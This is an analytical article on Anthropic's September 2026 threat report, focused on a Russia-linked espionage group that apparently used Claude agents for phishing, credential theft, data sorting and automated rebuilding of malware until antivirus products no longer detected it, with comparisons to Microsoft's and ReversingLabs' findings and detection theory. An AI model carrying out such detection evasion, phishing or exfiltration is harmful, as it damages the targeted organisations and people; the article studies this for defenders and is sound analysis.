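# Malware adaptation and kill-chain coverage in Anthropic's September 2026 threat report

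## The report and the terms it uses

Attackers have used AI models to rebuild malware (malicious software) after security products detected it, and to do work in most stages of a cyberattack, from studying targets to sorting stolen data. Both findings come from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which describes how people misused the company's Claude models and how Anthropic stopped the operations it found.

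The clearest example of the first finding is an espionage group whose AI tools checked whether security products recognised its malware, then changed and rebuilt it until the products no longer did. On the second, broader finding, Anthropic says that AI carried out or coordinated steps of the attack in a majority of the operations it describes, rather than only answering an attacker's questions in a chat window. People still chose the targets and reviewed the stolen material. Jayaprakash (2026), reporting for Reuters, wrote that they often acted as overseers and did less of the hands-on work.

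### Scope and selection

Anthropic published the report on 10 September 2026, after three others in 2025. It covers activity that the company's Threat Intelligence team disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. (Anthropic calls this period eight months in the introduction and six in the chapter on cyber operations, but gives the same dates for the cases in both.) The misuse falls into seven areas: cyber operations, surveillance, influence campaigns, fraud, the misuse of biology, the development of conventional weapons, and distillation (training one AI model on the outputs of another). The findings about malware and attack stages both come from the cyber chapter.

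News outlets quickly reported the findings without testing them. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (2026), for example, is a careful summary of Anthropic's text.

Anthropic selected the cases as "the most notable and novel threat activity" it has identified so far, and it states that they are not typical misuse. The report is therefore fairly good evidence that an attacker did a particular thing, but poor evidence of how common that thing is. Outside readers cannot tell how many routine cases there were for each notable one. The "majority" in the second finding is also a majority of a small, selected set, since the cyber chapter profiles only about half a dozen groups.

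In every cyber case, the attackers used Claude Haiku, Sonnet or Opus. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its more capable models, Fable and Mythos, and points to safeguards that greatly reduce their ability to do harmful cyber work. The only misuse case involving them was a distillation case. The evidence therefore doesn't show what attackers could do with Fable or Mythos if those safeguards failed.

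Anthropic labels each actor GTG, for Generative Threat Group, followed by a number. The label means only that Anthropic has seen the actor misusing AI. It can refer to one person, such as the French-speaking hacktivist GTG-50029, or to several loosely connected clusters of criminals with their own tools and working habits, such as GTG-50014. The label does not identify who is behind the activity, and Anthropic argues separately for any link to a government or known gang.

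Uplift, the other term that needs care, means how much AI adds to an attacker's abilities compared with working without it. Anthropic judges uplift by speed, scale and depth. Speed is how fast the attacker moves, and scale is how many victims the attacker can handle at once. Depth is vaguer, and is probably best read as how thoroughly an attacker can work through a given target. Assessing any of the three means comparing a campaign with a hypothetical version of it without AI. Anthropic relies on expert judgement for this, for example that several of these campaigns would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. The judgement may well be right, but it is an untested estimate. Anthropic also defines uplift partly as extra harm, which is different from extra capability. Elsewhere in the report, it separates autonomy from harm, noting that people directed every step of several of the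 most serious compromises.

### The kill chain

Anthropic thinks attackers can now use AI to work faster and more widely, with fewer resources, at every stage of the "cyber kill chain", the sequence of steps in an attack. It considers this a larger risk than AI writing exploits, which are code that takes advantage of software flaws. Many commentators worry most about exploits, and Anthropic accepts that they are a danger too.

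The phrase "kill chain" comes from the military. US targeting doctrine divides an attack on an adversary into six steps (find, fix, track, target, engage, assess), which form a chain because a failure at any step interrupts the whole process. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, who worked at the defence company Lockheed Martin, applied the idea to computer intrusions in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (2011). They had in mind well-funded groups that return to the same targets for years.

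The kill chain has seven stages. In reconnaissance, the intruder researches and selects targets. In weaponisation, the intruder combines an exploit with a remote-control program in a deliverable form, such as a document. Delivery sends this package to the target, and exploitation runs the intruder's code there, through a software flaw or by fooling the user. Installation gives the intruder a lasting foothold on the machine. Command and control opens a channel from that machine back to the intruder. Only then does the intruder carry out actions on objectives, which usually means stealing data but can also mean damaging it or moving on to other machines in the network.

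Hutchins and colleagues concluded from this that attackers have no built-in advantage. They argued that an intruder has to get through every stage, so a defender can stop the attack by blocking any one of them. Intruders also have to reuse tools and infrastructure to keep their operations economical, and each reuse gives the defender another chance to recognise them. Even a zero-day exploit, one for a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about, gains the intruder little if the rest of the operation relies on things the defender can already block.

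The conclusion holds only if defenders put countermeasures in place faster than attackers adapt. Hutchins and colleagues illustrate this with three attempts by one group over seven months. In December the defenders block the delivery and discover a new exploit. In March the group returns with the same exploit but new packaging and new delivery infrastructure, which gets past the defences at those two stages, though another defence still stops the attempt. By June the defenders have protection layered from weaponisation through to command and control. Each side has months to prepare for the next attempt. An attacker who can rework tools much faster than that makes the condition harder to meet, even if they change only one link of the chain.

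### ATT&CK, and a shorter list of stages

Defenders also use a much more detailed scheme, ATT&CK, which the American non-profit MITRE began in 2013. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* describe it as a knowledge base of how adversaries behave. Its tactics are attackers' goals, such as obtaining passwords, and its techniques are the ways of achieving them. MITRE builds the catalogue mainly from public reports of real incidents. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for October list 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for attacks on organisations' networks and cloud services, along with new entries on AI-enabled techniques.

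The main difference is that the kill chain is a sequence, while ATT&CK tactics have no fixed order. An intrusion may also skip some tactics, because an attacker's aims shift during the operation. ATT&CK also covers staying hidden, which the kill chain leaves out. Attackers hide from security products throughout an operation, so this has no natural place in a sequence. ATT&CK long had a single tactic for avoiding defences, but MITRE split it into Stealth and Defense Impairment in April, according to the April edition of MITRE's *Updates* (2026).

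The Lockheed Martin list is too fine in some places and too coarse in others for the 2026 cases. It was designed for malware that arrived by email attachment, website or USB stick, but an attacker who logs in with a stolen password needs no exploit and may install nothing. The last stage combines spreading through a network with stealing data, and the list has no separate stage for what happens to the data afterwards, which for an extortion gang is the purpose of the attack. A list of seven plainer stages fits these cases better.

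| Stage | What the attacker does | Nearest stage in Hutchins and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Chooses and studies targets | Reconnaissance |
| Preparation of tools | Writes, buys or adapts malware, fake websites and servers | Weaponisation |
| Initial access | First gets into a system or account | Delivery and exploitation |
| Persistence | Keeps that access over time | Installation, command and control |
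| Lateral movement | Spreads to other systems or accounts in the organisation | Actions on objectives |
| Collection and exfiltration | Gathers data and copies it out | Actions on objectives |
| Use of the proceeds | Sells the data, demands payment or exploits it as intelligence | No separate stage |

Attackers return to earlier stages during real operations. An attacker who has reached a new part of a network, for example, will usually do reconnaissance there before going further. Rebuilding detected malware can also belong to either of two stages. It counts as preparing tools if the attacker does it before releasing the malware, and as persistence if the attacker does it to replace an implant (malware that stays on a victim's device and takes instructions) that a security product has just found.

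### How security products recognise malware

Signature detection recognises malware by fixed features of a known file. For example, antivirus makers have agreed to treat one harmless text file as if it were a virus, so that customers can check their software works without handling a real one. EICAR, the European antivirus research institute that distributes the file, explains in *Download Anti Malware Testfile* that it is 68 characters long, contains no viral code and only prints a short message when run. Antivirus products detect it because it begins with exactly the agreed characters. If one of those characters is changed, a product looking for that text no longer finds it.

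Security products and analysts also identify files by their hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents. Any change to the contents will almost certainly produce a different hash, according to the hash standard from NIST, the US standards institute. A changed build, or compiled version, of a piece of malware therefore has a new hash even if it does exactly the same thing on the victim's machine. Defenders publish hashes as indicators of compromise, which are traces that others can search for, but these hashes match only the builds that somebody has already caught.

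Behavioural detection looks at what a program does. MITRE's *Behavior Prevention on Endpoint* (2019) defines it as analysing the activity of processes, files and other events on a device, without relying only on known signatures. Defenders apply the same idea to accounts and networks. A purely behavioural tool should not flag the test file, however it is written, because printing a line of text is harmless. It should stop a previously unseen program that starts collecting saved passwords and sending them to an unfamiliar server. An attacker can change that program's hash by rewriting it, but the new version still has to collect the passwords.

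Behavioural detection can disrupt legitimate software, which does some of the same things as malware. MITRE warns, for example, that blocking certain Windows management functions will also affect ordinary administrative tools, so defenders have to decide how much disruption they will accept.

The two methods differ in how much trouble they cause the attacker. The "Pyramid of Pain", devised by the security researcher David Bianco, ranks what defenders can detect by how much trouble its detection causes an attacker. *Summiting the Pyramid* (Adams, Daszczyszak and Luke, 2024) builds on this ranking. It places an attacker's methods above easily changed traces such as hashes, so detecting the methods causes the attacker more trouble.

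The weakness of signature-based detection predates attackers' use of AI. In 2013, NIST's *Guide to Malware Incident Prevention and Handling for Desktops and Laptops* warned that antivirus software was highly effective against known malware but much less effective against customised malware. Ready-made toolkits had by then made customisation trivial even for unskilled attackers, and the guide said it was unsurprising that products based largely on signatures could not keep up. It recommended using several kinds of detection together, and said that good antivirus products already watched for suspicious activity as well as scanning for known files. AI could change how much skilled work an attacker must do to exploit the weakness of signatures repeatedly against a defender who keeps updating.

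### From chatbots to agents

That reduction in work depends on agents. Gradient Institute's *New report examines risks and controls for AI agents*, which introduces a study for the Australian AI Safety Institute, explains that a chatbot answers and waits, while an agent acts, checks the results and tries something else when things go wrong. A programmer who asks a chatbot to fix a faulty program gets back code, then has to run it, read the error message and ask again. An agent with access to the same computer can run the code, read the error and revise the code itself until the program runs.

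Someone still has to set the agent's goal and give it tools, and the agent needs a signal of success. In ordinary programming, that signal is a passing test. An attacker can use a security product's verdict the same way.

In orchestration, one AI system divides an operation into tasks, assigns them to agents or tools and acts on the results, so several lines of work can run in parallel. Anthropic found cases across the whole range of autonomy. Some actors used Claude in conversation, as an engineering assistant. Others had it run commands inside a victim's network while a person made each targeting decision. In the most autonomous cases, groups of agents worked for hours or days with little supervision.

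Hutchins and colleagues assumed in 2011 that the malware of serious espionage groups needed a person to operate it. In their account, once the control channel was open, the intruder had "hands on the keyboard" inside the network, and every later step went at the speed of a person typing. In several of the 2026 cases, an AI agent did much of the work that this person would have done by hand.

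## A Russian espionage operation that used AI from reconnaissance to data theft

GTG-20006, Anthropic's name for the espionage group that used AI to rebuild its malware after it was detected, spied mainly on government, military and diplomatic staff in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and on companies that make drone technology. AI also helped the attackers find targets, deceive them, work inside their systems and sort through the stolen data. CyberScoop called the operation the most extensive of the cyber cases in Anthropic's report.

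Anthropic doesn't say when the operation took place or how many people ran it. Microsoft (2026) had been watching one part of it, an attack on hotel Wi-Fi networks, since early May. According to The Insider's *Russia-linked hackers used Claude agents to target Ukraine* (2026), Anthropic blocked accounts linked to the group.

### Who the attackers targeted

Anthropic identified more than 20 organisations that the group targeted, including government ministries, defence and intelligence bodies, embassies, think tanks and defence companies. Most were in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, with some in the Middle East and Asia. The group also targeted people connected to US foreign policy. The common themes were Ukraine and the supply chain for military drones, but a government shipping body in Southeast Asia and a government technology authority in North Africa fit neither.

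The 20 organisations include those that appeared only in the group's planning or reconnaissance, so the attackers may not have got into the systems of all of them. CyberScoop wrote that the campaign "hit" more than 20 organisations, which overstates what Anthropic found.

The total of "more than 20" also seems inconsistent with Anthropic's statement that the group scanned email and remote-access systems at more than two dozen Ukrainian government organisations. Anthropic probably left some of these organisations out of the total, since they alone would bring it to at least 25. Scanning is a preliminary step in which attackers check from outside what systems an organisation has, and Anthropic doesn't say how many of the scanned organisations the group went on to breach.

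### How firmly Anthropic attributes it to Russia

Anthropic puts the case under the heading "Russian espionage", but in the text it says only that its attribution is "consistent with" public reporting that links the actor to Midnight Blizzard. This hacking group is also known as APT29 and Cozy Bear, and Western intelligence agencies have attributed it to the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service (Martin, 2026, *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*).

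The link to the SVR therefore depends on several judgements by different organisations. Anthropic matches what it saw on its platform to an actor that others have described. Microsoft attributes the hotel Wi-Fi campaign to a sub-group of Midnight Blizzard, and governments tie Midnight Blizzard to the SVR. Anthropic's account of the case doesn't mention the SVR.

Anthropic's published evidence for its attribution is fairly thin. One of the operators is a Russian speaker with the handle "JackPoterz", whose methods and targets resemble those of Russian state espionage. The language is weak evidence, since many criminals also speak Russian. The targets are better evidence, because an ordinary criminal gang would have little obvious use for the private conversations of former Ukrainian officials, or reason to spend days taking apart a drone's vision system. The group's technical skill adds little,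 because Anthropic argues elsewhere in the report that AI has made sophistication an unreliable guide to who is behind an attack.

The attribution is probably right, but it doesn't independently confirm earlier public reporting. Anthropic doesn't say whether it would have reached the same conclusion without that reporting. The Russian Embassy in Washington did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

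### What AI did at each stage

Anthropic says the group used AI "at every point in their operations". During reconnaissance, the group used it to identify the email and remote-access systems organisations used, gather information from public sources, and build lists of phishing targets.

The attackers used AI-assisted workflows to maintain two families of Windows implants, a kit for breaking into phones, a program that stole passwords saved in browsers, a phishing platform that imitated government bodies and other organisations, and a console for managing hijacked accounts. Other workflows chose and registered web domains for the phishing campaigns and set up the servers behind them. A long phishing campaign needs a lot of this work because defenders keep blocking the domains and servers they discover.

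AI also ran much of the phishing, through automated workflows that sent the emails and checked for successful compromises. The group mainly got in through a form of phishing that abuses the genuine sign-in process for cloud email to trick victims into approving the attacker's access to their accounts. The attackers could then read an organisation's mail without exploiting a flaw in the email software or installing anything on the organisation's computers.

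The group reached other people through hotels. It broke into at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi and redirected guests' traffic to its own servers, which were set up to offer malware for Windows, Android and iOS devices. It combined guest information from hotel management systems with data from the guests' devices to decide whom to pursue further. It was particularly interested in people associated with Ukraine, including officials and drone manufacturers.

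Inside victims' networks, AI carried out parts of the intrusions under the attackers' direction, running commands, collecting passwords and moving from one system to another.

AI also helped the group keep its access by automating the registration of attacker-controlled devices in victims' cloud environments. Scheduled jobs renewed stolen access tokens (the digital passes that keep a user logged in) and collected files from victims' cloud storage without human involvement. An organisation that responds to such a breach only by resetting a password may therefore leave the attackers another way in. It also needs to check which devices are registered and cancel existing tokens.

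Finally, AI extracted and organised hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data, some of it from bulk exports of whole mailboxes. AI may have saved the group the most labour in the sorting. A stolen mailbox is of little use to an espionage service until somebody finds the useful messages, and a team of analysts would need a long time to search that much data. Anthropic doesn't say how good the sorting was or whether people had to redo any of it.

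### What people did

According to Anthropic, a person made each targeting decision, while Claude ran commands, harvested credentials and copied data out of victims' networks. The phishing workflows ran on "skills", which are reusable sets of instructions for Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The operator's main job in the phishing operation was to modify these skills when they needed improvement.

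Anthropic places this operation in the middle of its range of autonomy, but also cites it as an example of AI's increasingly autonomous role. Both descriptions are fair, because people directed the intrusions while much of the upkeep, such as renewing tokens and rebuilding detected malware, was automated.

Under this arrangement, people make the decisions that depend on knowing what the attackers want. An agent can check whether a stolen token still works, but a person has to decide whether a drone supplier's mailbox is worth accessing.

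### What the attackers obtained

Anthropic lists more organisations as targets than it reports as breached. The organisations that lost mail, the Wi-Fi companies and the North African authority add up to roughly a dozen at minimum, depending on how much these groups overlap. The table separates what the attackers achieved from what remains unclear.

| Target | What the attackers did | Not reported |
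|---|---|---|
| More than two dozen Ukrainian government organisations | Scanned email and remote-access systems | How many they breached |
| Diplomatic and government staff using cloud email | Took mail from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office and a military education institute | How much mail they took |
| Drone component manufacturers | Exported mailboxes in bulk from at least two | Whether these two are among the eight above |
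| A military drone maker | Targeted it | Whether they got in |
| A drone vision system | Stole its complete software development kit | Which company they stole it from |
| Hotel Wi-Fi companies | Compromised at least three and redirected guests' traffic | How many guests' devices they infected |
| WhatsApp users | Took over accounts and copied conversations in Russian and Ukrainian; targets included at least two former senior Ukrainian officials | How many accounts they took over |
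| Users of camera streaming services | Gained access to live video | How many cameras, and whose |
| A North African government technology authority | Copied more than 300,000 identity records and registry data on over half a million companies | Why they wanted the data |

The drone theft seems the most directly useful to a country at war with Ukraine. The attackers spent several days reverse-engineering the stolen software development kit, which contains the code and tools engineers need to build on a product, to learn how the vision system was designed. They recovered the system's architecture, a list of its hardware components, the names of its suppliers and details of an unannounced product. This information could help an adversary copy the system or look for weaknesses in it, and the supplier details could help it choose further companies to attack. Anthropic doesn't say what the attackers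 did with the information.

The North African breach was the largest by number of records. The attackers stole credentials for a remote-access system and used them to take over the server that controlled accounts across the authority. The breach had no obvious connection to Ukraine or drones.

Anthropic doesn't name the victims, so outsiders can't easily check these outcomes with them. It did publish indicators of compromise, which Martin contrasts with similar reporting from OpenAI. Security teams can use the indicators to search their own systems for traces of the group. A match could show that the group had been there, but not how it had used AI.

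### How much of the result was due to AI

Anthropic describes AI's role at each stage and lists the thefts separately, rarely connecting the two. For example, it says that AI harvested credentials and moved through victims' networks, but not that AI did so at the North African authority. *ISS* (Whitehead, 2026), an article on the news site iAfrica, nevertheless credits AI agents with that breach. Martin writes that the group used Claude to reverse-engineer the drone vision system, but Anthropic says only that the attackers spent several days reverse-engineering it. Both claims are plausible, given how heavily the group relied on AI.

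Anthropic also doesn't say whether AI or a person found the flaws in the camera services, or what AI contributed to the break-ins at the Wi-Fi companies. The evidence for AI's role is stronger for the phishing, because Anthropic describes specific workflows and how the operator maintained them.

It's also hard to know what the group would have achieved without AI. If the attribution is right, this was an established state espionage group that already had skilled staff, unlike a lone hacktivist who might not have managed the attacks without AI. Riley (2026), in *Anthropic says AI now lets lone operators run state-level hacking campaigns*, notes that none of the intrusions in the report relied on a novel technique. AI therefore probably helped this group mainly by letting it work faster and handle more victims and data, and less by giving it new abilities.

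Anthropic says that automation made the group faster, but it doesn't give timings for the intrusions or compare them with the group's earlier campaigns. Knowing the number of operators would also help show how much difference AI made. If three people ran the whole operation, AI probably replaced a lot of labour, but a team of fifty might have managed much of it without AI.

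## Malware rebuilt after each detection

Anthropic concludes from GTG-20006's automated rebuilding of detected malware that AI has "inverted the cost back onto defenders". That is plausible for detection that recognises particular files, but much less so for detection based on what malware does. Anthropic published none of the figures that would show how far the burden shifted in this case.

### The older contest

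Espionage groups have traditionally written their own malware and used it until defenders learned to recognise it. Once security companies had a signature, the group had to rework or replace the tool, and defenders then had to learn to recognise the new version. Changing the tool took skilled people's time, so a good signature slowed the group down even if it arrived late.

One example is APT1, a hacking group that the American security company Mandiant exposed in February 2013 and linked to a unit of the Chinese army. Mandiant published more than 3,000 of the group's indicators of compromise, including domain names and malware hashes, according to SecurityWeek. Mandiant later found that APT1 was still active but was moving to new tools and infrastructure. SiliconANGLE's *China's APT groups can't stop hacking US* (2014) reported, using Mandiant's figures, that APT1 returned to normal operations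 within 160 days and that APT12, another Chinese group exposed at about the same time, took 150 days.

These figures probably overstate how long the rebuilding took. Both groups moved to new infrastructure quickly, and Mandiant thought they had deliberately delayed their return after the Chinese New Year holiday. Some of the delay may have been due to political caution.

FireEye (2014), which had by then bought Mandiant, reported that the groups did not change their general methods or the indicators Mandiant had kept to itself. The attackers seem to have replaced only what they knew defenders could recognise. That saved them work, but defenders could still use the indicators they hadn't published.

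### What Anthropic says changed

In Anthropic's account, AI agents monitored whether known security products detected the group's malware. If a product did, the agents altered and rebuilt the malware until it was undetected. The group then made the new build available for live operations.

The group also used Claude inside victims' networks, where it identified, modified and redeployed implants that security products had flagged. An organisation that removes a flagged implant may therefore soon face a new version if the attackers still have another way in.

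It's not clear how much people were involved in modifying the malware. Anthropic says in one place that agents did this autonomously, and in another that the actor used Claude to do it. Both could be true if people set up the workflow, left it running and stepped in when it needed improvement, as they did in the phishing operation.

"Undetected" here means only that the products the agents were monitoring did not recognise the build at that moment. Another product might have recognised it, or the same product might have done so after its next update. An organisation's private detection rules might also have caught it. An agent can change malware in response to a detection only if it learns of the detection, so private rules may keep working for longer than published ones, as Mandiant's unreleased indicators did.

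Anthropic doesn't say how many times the agents rebuilt the malware, how long each cycle took, or which products the malware evaded. It also doesn't say how often or for how long rebuilt malware ran undetected on victims' machines. The group stole a lot of data, but this is weak evidence that the rebuilding worked, because the group's main route into cloud mailboxes didn't require malware on the victims' computers.

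### An illustrative calculation

Without published timings, an invented example can at least show why the speed of rebuilding matters. Suppose that no product recognises a new build at first, and that it runs for D days before a signature reaches customers. The attacker replaces it R days after that. Each build is then in use for D + R days, and the signature blocks it for the last R of them. The share of the time for which the signature blocks the current build is:

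R / (D + R)

The table uses a D of 10 days throughout. These are illustrative numbers, not estimates of what GTG-20006 or any security company achieved.

| Time the attacker takes to replace a recognised build (R) | Share of the time the signature blocks the current build | Builds per year |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 75% | 9 |
| 5 days | 33% | 24 |
| 4 hours | 1.6% | 36 |

The defenders are equally fast in all three rows. In the last row, their signature is almost useless because the attacker abandons the build four hours after the signature arrives. Cutting the replacement time from 30 days to 5 accounts for more than half of the fall in protection, and a well-organised group might manage that without AI.

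Defenders can improve the result by reducing D. If the attacker takes four hours to replace a build, a signature that arrives within four hours blocks the current build half the time, and one that arrives within one hour blocks it 80% of the time. Defenders are automating this work too. Virtualization Review's *Pyramid of Pain and AI* (2026) describes TITAN, a Microsoft system that uses machine learning to identify malicious indicators and sends them automatically to the company's security products.

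Faster distribution helps only after someone has noticed the malware. Someone will probably soon notice a file that criminals send to a million people, but a build that an espionage group uses against a dozen officials may stay hidden for much longer. In that case, most of D may be the time before anyone notices the malware.

The formula also assumes that the attacker replaces every copy of a build at once, but an old copy may stay on a forgotten machine, where a late signature can still detect it. Nor does the formula account for blocked updates. Anthropic says that some of GTG-20006's Windows malware was designed to stop victims' machines from receiving security updates, so a new signature might never reach them, although a computer that stops updating is itself a warning sign.

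The share of time blocked also doesn't measure harm. Even in the first row, where the signature works 75% of the time, the attacker gets ten unblocked days with every build, which is more than enough to copy a mailbox.

### Who pays for each cycle

Anthropic's argument is about cost as well as speed. In the example, an attacker who replaces builds within four hours has to make four times as many as one who takes 30 days. If each rebuild required the same skilled labour as before, moving faster would raise the attacker's costs.

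AI helps the attacker if it makes each rebuild take much less work. Suppose, again for illustration, that a rebuild takes ten working days by hand and a signature takes the defender one. At nine builds a year, the attacker spends about 90 working days and the defender about 9. If agents did the rebuilding and a person spent an hour supervising each rebuild, 36 builds a year would take the attacker less than one working week and the defender 36 days. The balance would be inverted, with the attacker's effort falling from ten times the defender's to about an eighth of it.

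The real imbalance is probably smaller, partly because defenders share the work. A security company can automate signature writing and send each signature to all of its customers. Virtualization Review says that about 560,000 new malicious files appear every day, far too many for companies to produce a signature for each. An espionage group that made a new build every four hours would add only six files a day to that total. The greater burden probably falls on the victims, who are unprotected for longer and may have to investigate a break-in that a signature would once have stopped.

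The attacker also takes on a new risk by using a commercial AI model. Anthropic could observe the workflow and cut off the attacker's access to the model, but no AI company would have seen a programmer rebuild the same malware by hand. An attacker can reduce this risk by running an openly available model on their own computers, though the agent may be less capable.

### The same contest at human pace

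A case from 2025 suggests that a determined group can replace its malware quickly without an automated cycle like the one GTG-20006 used. COLDRIVER, another Russian state-sponsored group, targets policy advisers, dissidents and people at non-governmental organisations. In May 2025, Google's researchers publicly disclosed the group's LOSTKEYS malware. Google's report *To Be (A Robot) or Not to Be* (Shields, 2025) says that COLDRIVER was using new malware five days later, and that Google had not seen LOSTKEYS since the disclosure.

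COLDRIVER may have taken longer than five days to write the new malware. Shields doesn't know how long it had been in development, so the group may have had some of it ready in case defenders discovered the old one. A replacement prepared in advance makes R short even if the programming is slow.

The first new backdoor, a program that gives an attacker continuing access to a machine, was awkward to operate and hard to extend. Google saw the group use it only twice, over two weeks in late May, before the group abandoned it for a more flexible one. Shields judges that it was a hasty stopgap. The group later simplified the program that delivered the backdoor, which accidentally made its activity easier for Google to track, and then made the delivery more complicated again.

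COLDRIVER kept changing the delivery program until at least September but did not change the second backdoor. Shields infers that the group was worried about defenders detecting the delivery and confident that they were less likely to detect the backdoor. Like the Chinese groups in 2013, COLDRIVER seems to have put its effort into the parts it expected defenders to recognise.

Anthropic's report says that capable attackers can now, "at least in theory", get past traditional detections faster than defenders can develop and deploy them. In the example, this means that the attacker's response time (R) is shorter than the signature's delay (D), so the signature blocks the current build less than half the time. If signatures take ten days to arrive, an attacker who needs five days to respond already meets that condition, so beating a slow signature is not new. AI might let attackers do this after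 every detection, for months, without exhausting their programmers or resorting to clumsy stopgaps.

The hedge is justified, since nobody outside Anthropic can compare GTG-20006's speed with that of the security companies it was trying to evade. The sentence about inverted costs depends on the same missing figures but isn't hedged. Earlier in the case study, Anthropic writes more carefully that AI "threatens" defenders' ability to impose costs through static detections alone (static detections, such as signatures, look for fixed features). That wording fits the evidence better, because Anthropic has good evidence that the group built the cycle and used it in its operations, but has not shown publicly that the cycle was consistently faster than the defenders.

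### Detection that survives a rebuild

The calculation assumes that every new build makes the old detection useless. This is true of detections that match a file's hash, but many others look for something that a rebuild may leave unchanged. David Bianco's "Pyramid of Pain" helps to separate these two kinds of detection. Bianco devised it in 2013, drawing on Mandiant's APT1 report, according to Virtualization Review. He added hashes as the bottom level the following year, according to SOCRadar.

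The pyramid has six levels, with the most easily changed at the bottom. The middle column of the table follows the explanation in Bianco's security conference talk, *The Pyramid of Pain* (2014). The last column compares that explanation with what Anthropic reports about GTG-20006.

| Level, from the bottom up | What the attacker has to do once defenders recognise it | What AI did for GTG-20006 |
|---|---|---|
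| Hash values | Make any change to the file | Rebuilt detected malware |
| IP addresses | Move to another address | Set up servers |
| Domain names | Register another domain, usually for a fee | Researched and registered domains |
| Network and host artifacts, meaning traces that malware leaves on a network or device | Remove or disguise the trace | Not reported |
| Tools | Find or write a new tool, test it and learn to use it | Reworked existing tools |
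| Tactics, techniques and procedures | Learn a different way of working | Not reported |

Bianco considered hashes the most trustworthy indicators, because a match almost certainly means the file is the known malicious one. He also considered them "probably the least useful", because they change so easily.

AI may have changed the fifth level most. Bianco called forcing an attacker to adopt a new tool "a real victory" because the attacker then had to spend time on testing and training. GTG-20006's agents did some of this work automatically. If an agent also operates the finished tool, the attacker may need less training.

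A rebuilt tool isn't necessarily a new one, though. Bianco described a team that kept encountering the same malware for more than a year. The attackers could easily change how it communicated over the network, because that part was separate from the rest of the program. The defenders eventually noticed a distinctive function in the part that never changed, and from then on they could detect the malware reliably. Frequent rebuilding can even help defenders find such code, since each build they catch gives them another version to compare. The security company ReversingLabs, for instance, found only two code variants among five builds of one piece of malware that it linked to GTG-20006.

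At the top of the pyramid, the number of rebuilds hardly matters. Suppose that defenders detect the way a program collects saved passwords, and that the attacker needs 180 days to find another way of getting them. If the detection takes ten days to reach customers, it works for 180 of every 190 days, or 95% of the time. The attacker could produce a new build every four hours without changing that figure. The example favours the defenders by assuming that they spot the behaviour every time, but it shows why the result for signatures doesn't carry over to behavioural detection.

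The main doubt is whether attackers who use AI would need 180 days. Bianco put methods at the top because they reflect people's training, and people find retraining very hard. An AI model may already be able to do the same job in many other ways, so this reason is weaker than it was in 2013. Virtualization Review similarly says that AI lets attackers adopt new techniques very quickly, although it still considers behaviour the most durable thing to detect.

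Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, gives a better reason. It argues that attack methods depend on the technology of the targeted computers, so they stay largely the same when the attacker starts using AI. A program that steals saved passwords has to get them from where the browser keeps them, whether a person or a model wrote it. AI can help an attacker more quickly find the methods that the victim's system allows, but it can't add to them.

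Behavioural detection can also be vulnerable to the rebuild cycle because its rules look for particular conditions. An agent that learns a product has flagged its malware may be able to find a variation that the rules miss. Anthropic doesn't say whether GTG-20006's agents were working around signatures, behavioural rules or both.

Behavioural detection also works only where defenders can see the behaviour. Products that monitor a computer capture little of what happens inside its web browser, according to Virtualization Review, so an attack through a genuine sign-in page can look like ordinary browsing. GTG-20006 stole cloud email this way. Better malware detection on the victims' computers would probably not have stopped those thefts, regardless of how quickly the group rebuilt its malware, because the evidence was in the sign-in records of the victims' cloud accounts.

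## What Microsoft and ReversingLabs saw of the same operation

Microsoft and the security company ReversingLabs both published findings that fit Anthropic's description of GTG-20006 and the hotel campaign, and that suggest the malware changed often. The findings don't confirm that AI agents rebuilt the malware by themselves after each detection, or that the new builds stayed hidden for long.

Each company saw a different part of the operation. Anthropic could see what the group did with Claude. Microsoft runs the cloud email service the group was breaking into and has security software running on customers' devices. ReversingLabs collects and analyses malware files.

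### Microsoft's account of the hotel campaign

Microsoft published *CaptiveCrunch* on 31 July 2026, almost six weeks before Anthropic's report. The title is Microsoft's name for the hotel campaign, which it attributes to a sub-group of Midnight Blizzard that it calls Storm-2945.

Microsoft provides the best public dates for the operation. It reports that Storm-2945 had been running AI-assisted phishing against cloud accounts since February 2026 and manipulating hotel networks since early May. From 16 July the group combined the two, so that some guests who joined hotel Wi-Fi faced the same kind of sign-in phishing.

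The affected venues were in several countries but used similar equipment and management systems, so Microsoft suspected that the attackers had compromised services that many venues shared, rather than breaking into hotels one at a time. Anthropic later found that the group had compromised at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi, which fits Microsoft's suspicion well.

The two accounts also match on several other points.

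| | Anthropic on GTG-20006 | Microsoft on Storm-2945 |
|---|---|---|
| Way into cloud email | Phishing through the genuine sign-in process | The same, since February |
| Keeping access | Registered the attackers' devices in victims' cloud environments | The same |
| Malware offered to hotel guests | For Windows, Android and iOS | For Windows, with signs of an Android version |
| Security updates on victims' computers | Some malware blocked them | Some malware blocked them |
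| Use of AI | At every point in the operations | In "a significant portion" of the operations |

The name of one tool on Anthropic's list also nearly matches the label under which the main implant in Microsoft's account posed as ordinary software.

Anthropic's case study doesn't use the name Storm-2945 and says only that Microsoft had reported on the method used in the hotels. Martin explicitly made the connection to Storm-2945 the day after Anthropic's report came out. Given the overlaps, the two labels very likely refer to the same people, or at least to teams that shared tools. They may not cover exactly the same activity, since each company defines a group by what it can see.

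Microsoft's July report also corroborates only part of Anthropic's case. It doesn't cover the stolen drone software, the hijacked WhatsApp accounts, the camera services or the North African breach. It doesn't count victims either, whereas Anthropic counted at least eight organisations that lost mail. The Hacker News pointed out on 1 August that the published reports on the hotel campaign gave no numbers for successful infections or stolen accounts, so outsiders couldn't tell how often a redirected guest became a victim.

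### The link to Russian intelligence

Microsoft gives more reasons for its attribution than Anthropic does. It reports technical similarities between Storm-2945 and Storm-2372, another sub-group of Midnight Blizzard, which was known for the same kind of sign-in phishing throughout 2025. Microsoft also cites how the attackers extracted email, their use of commercial messaging apps to approach victims, and their choice of victims.

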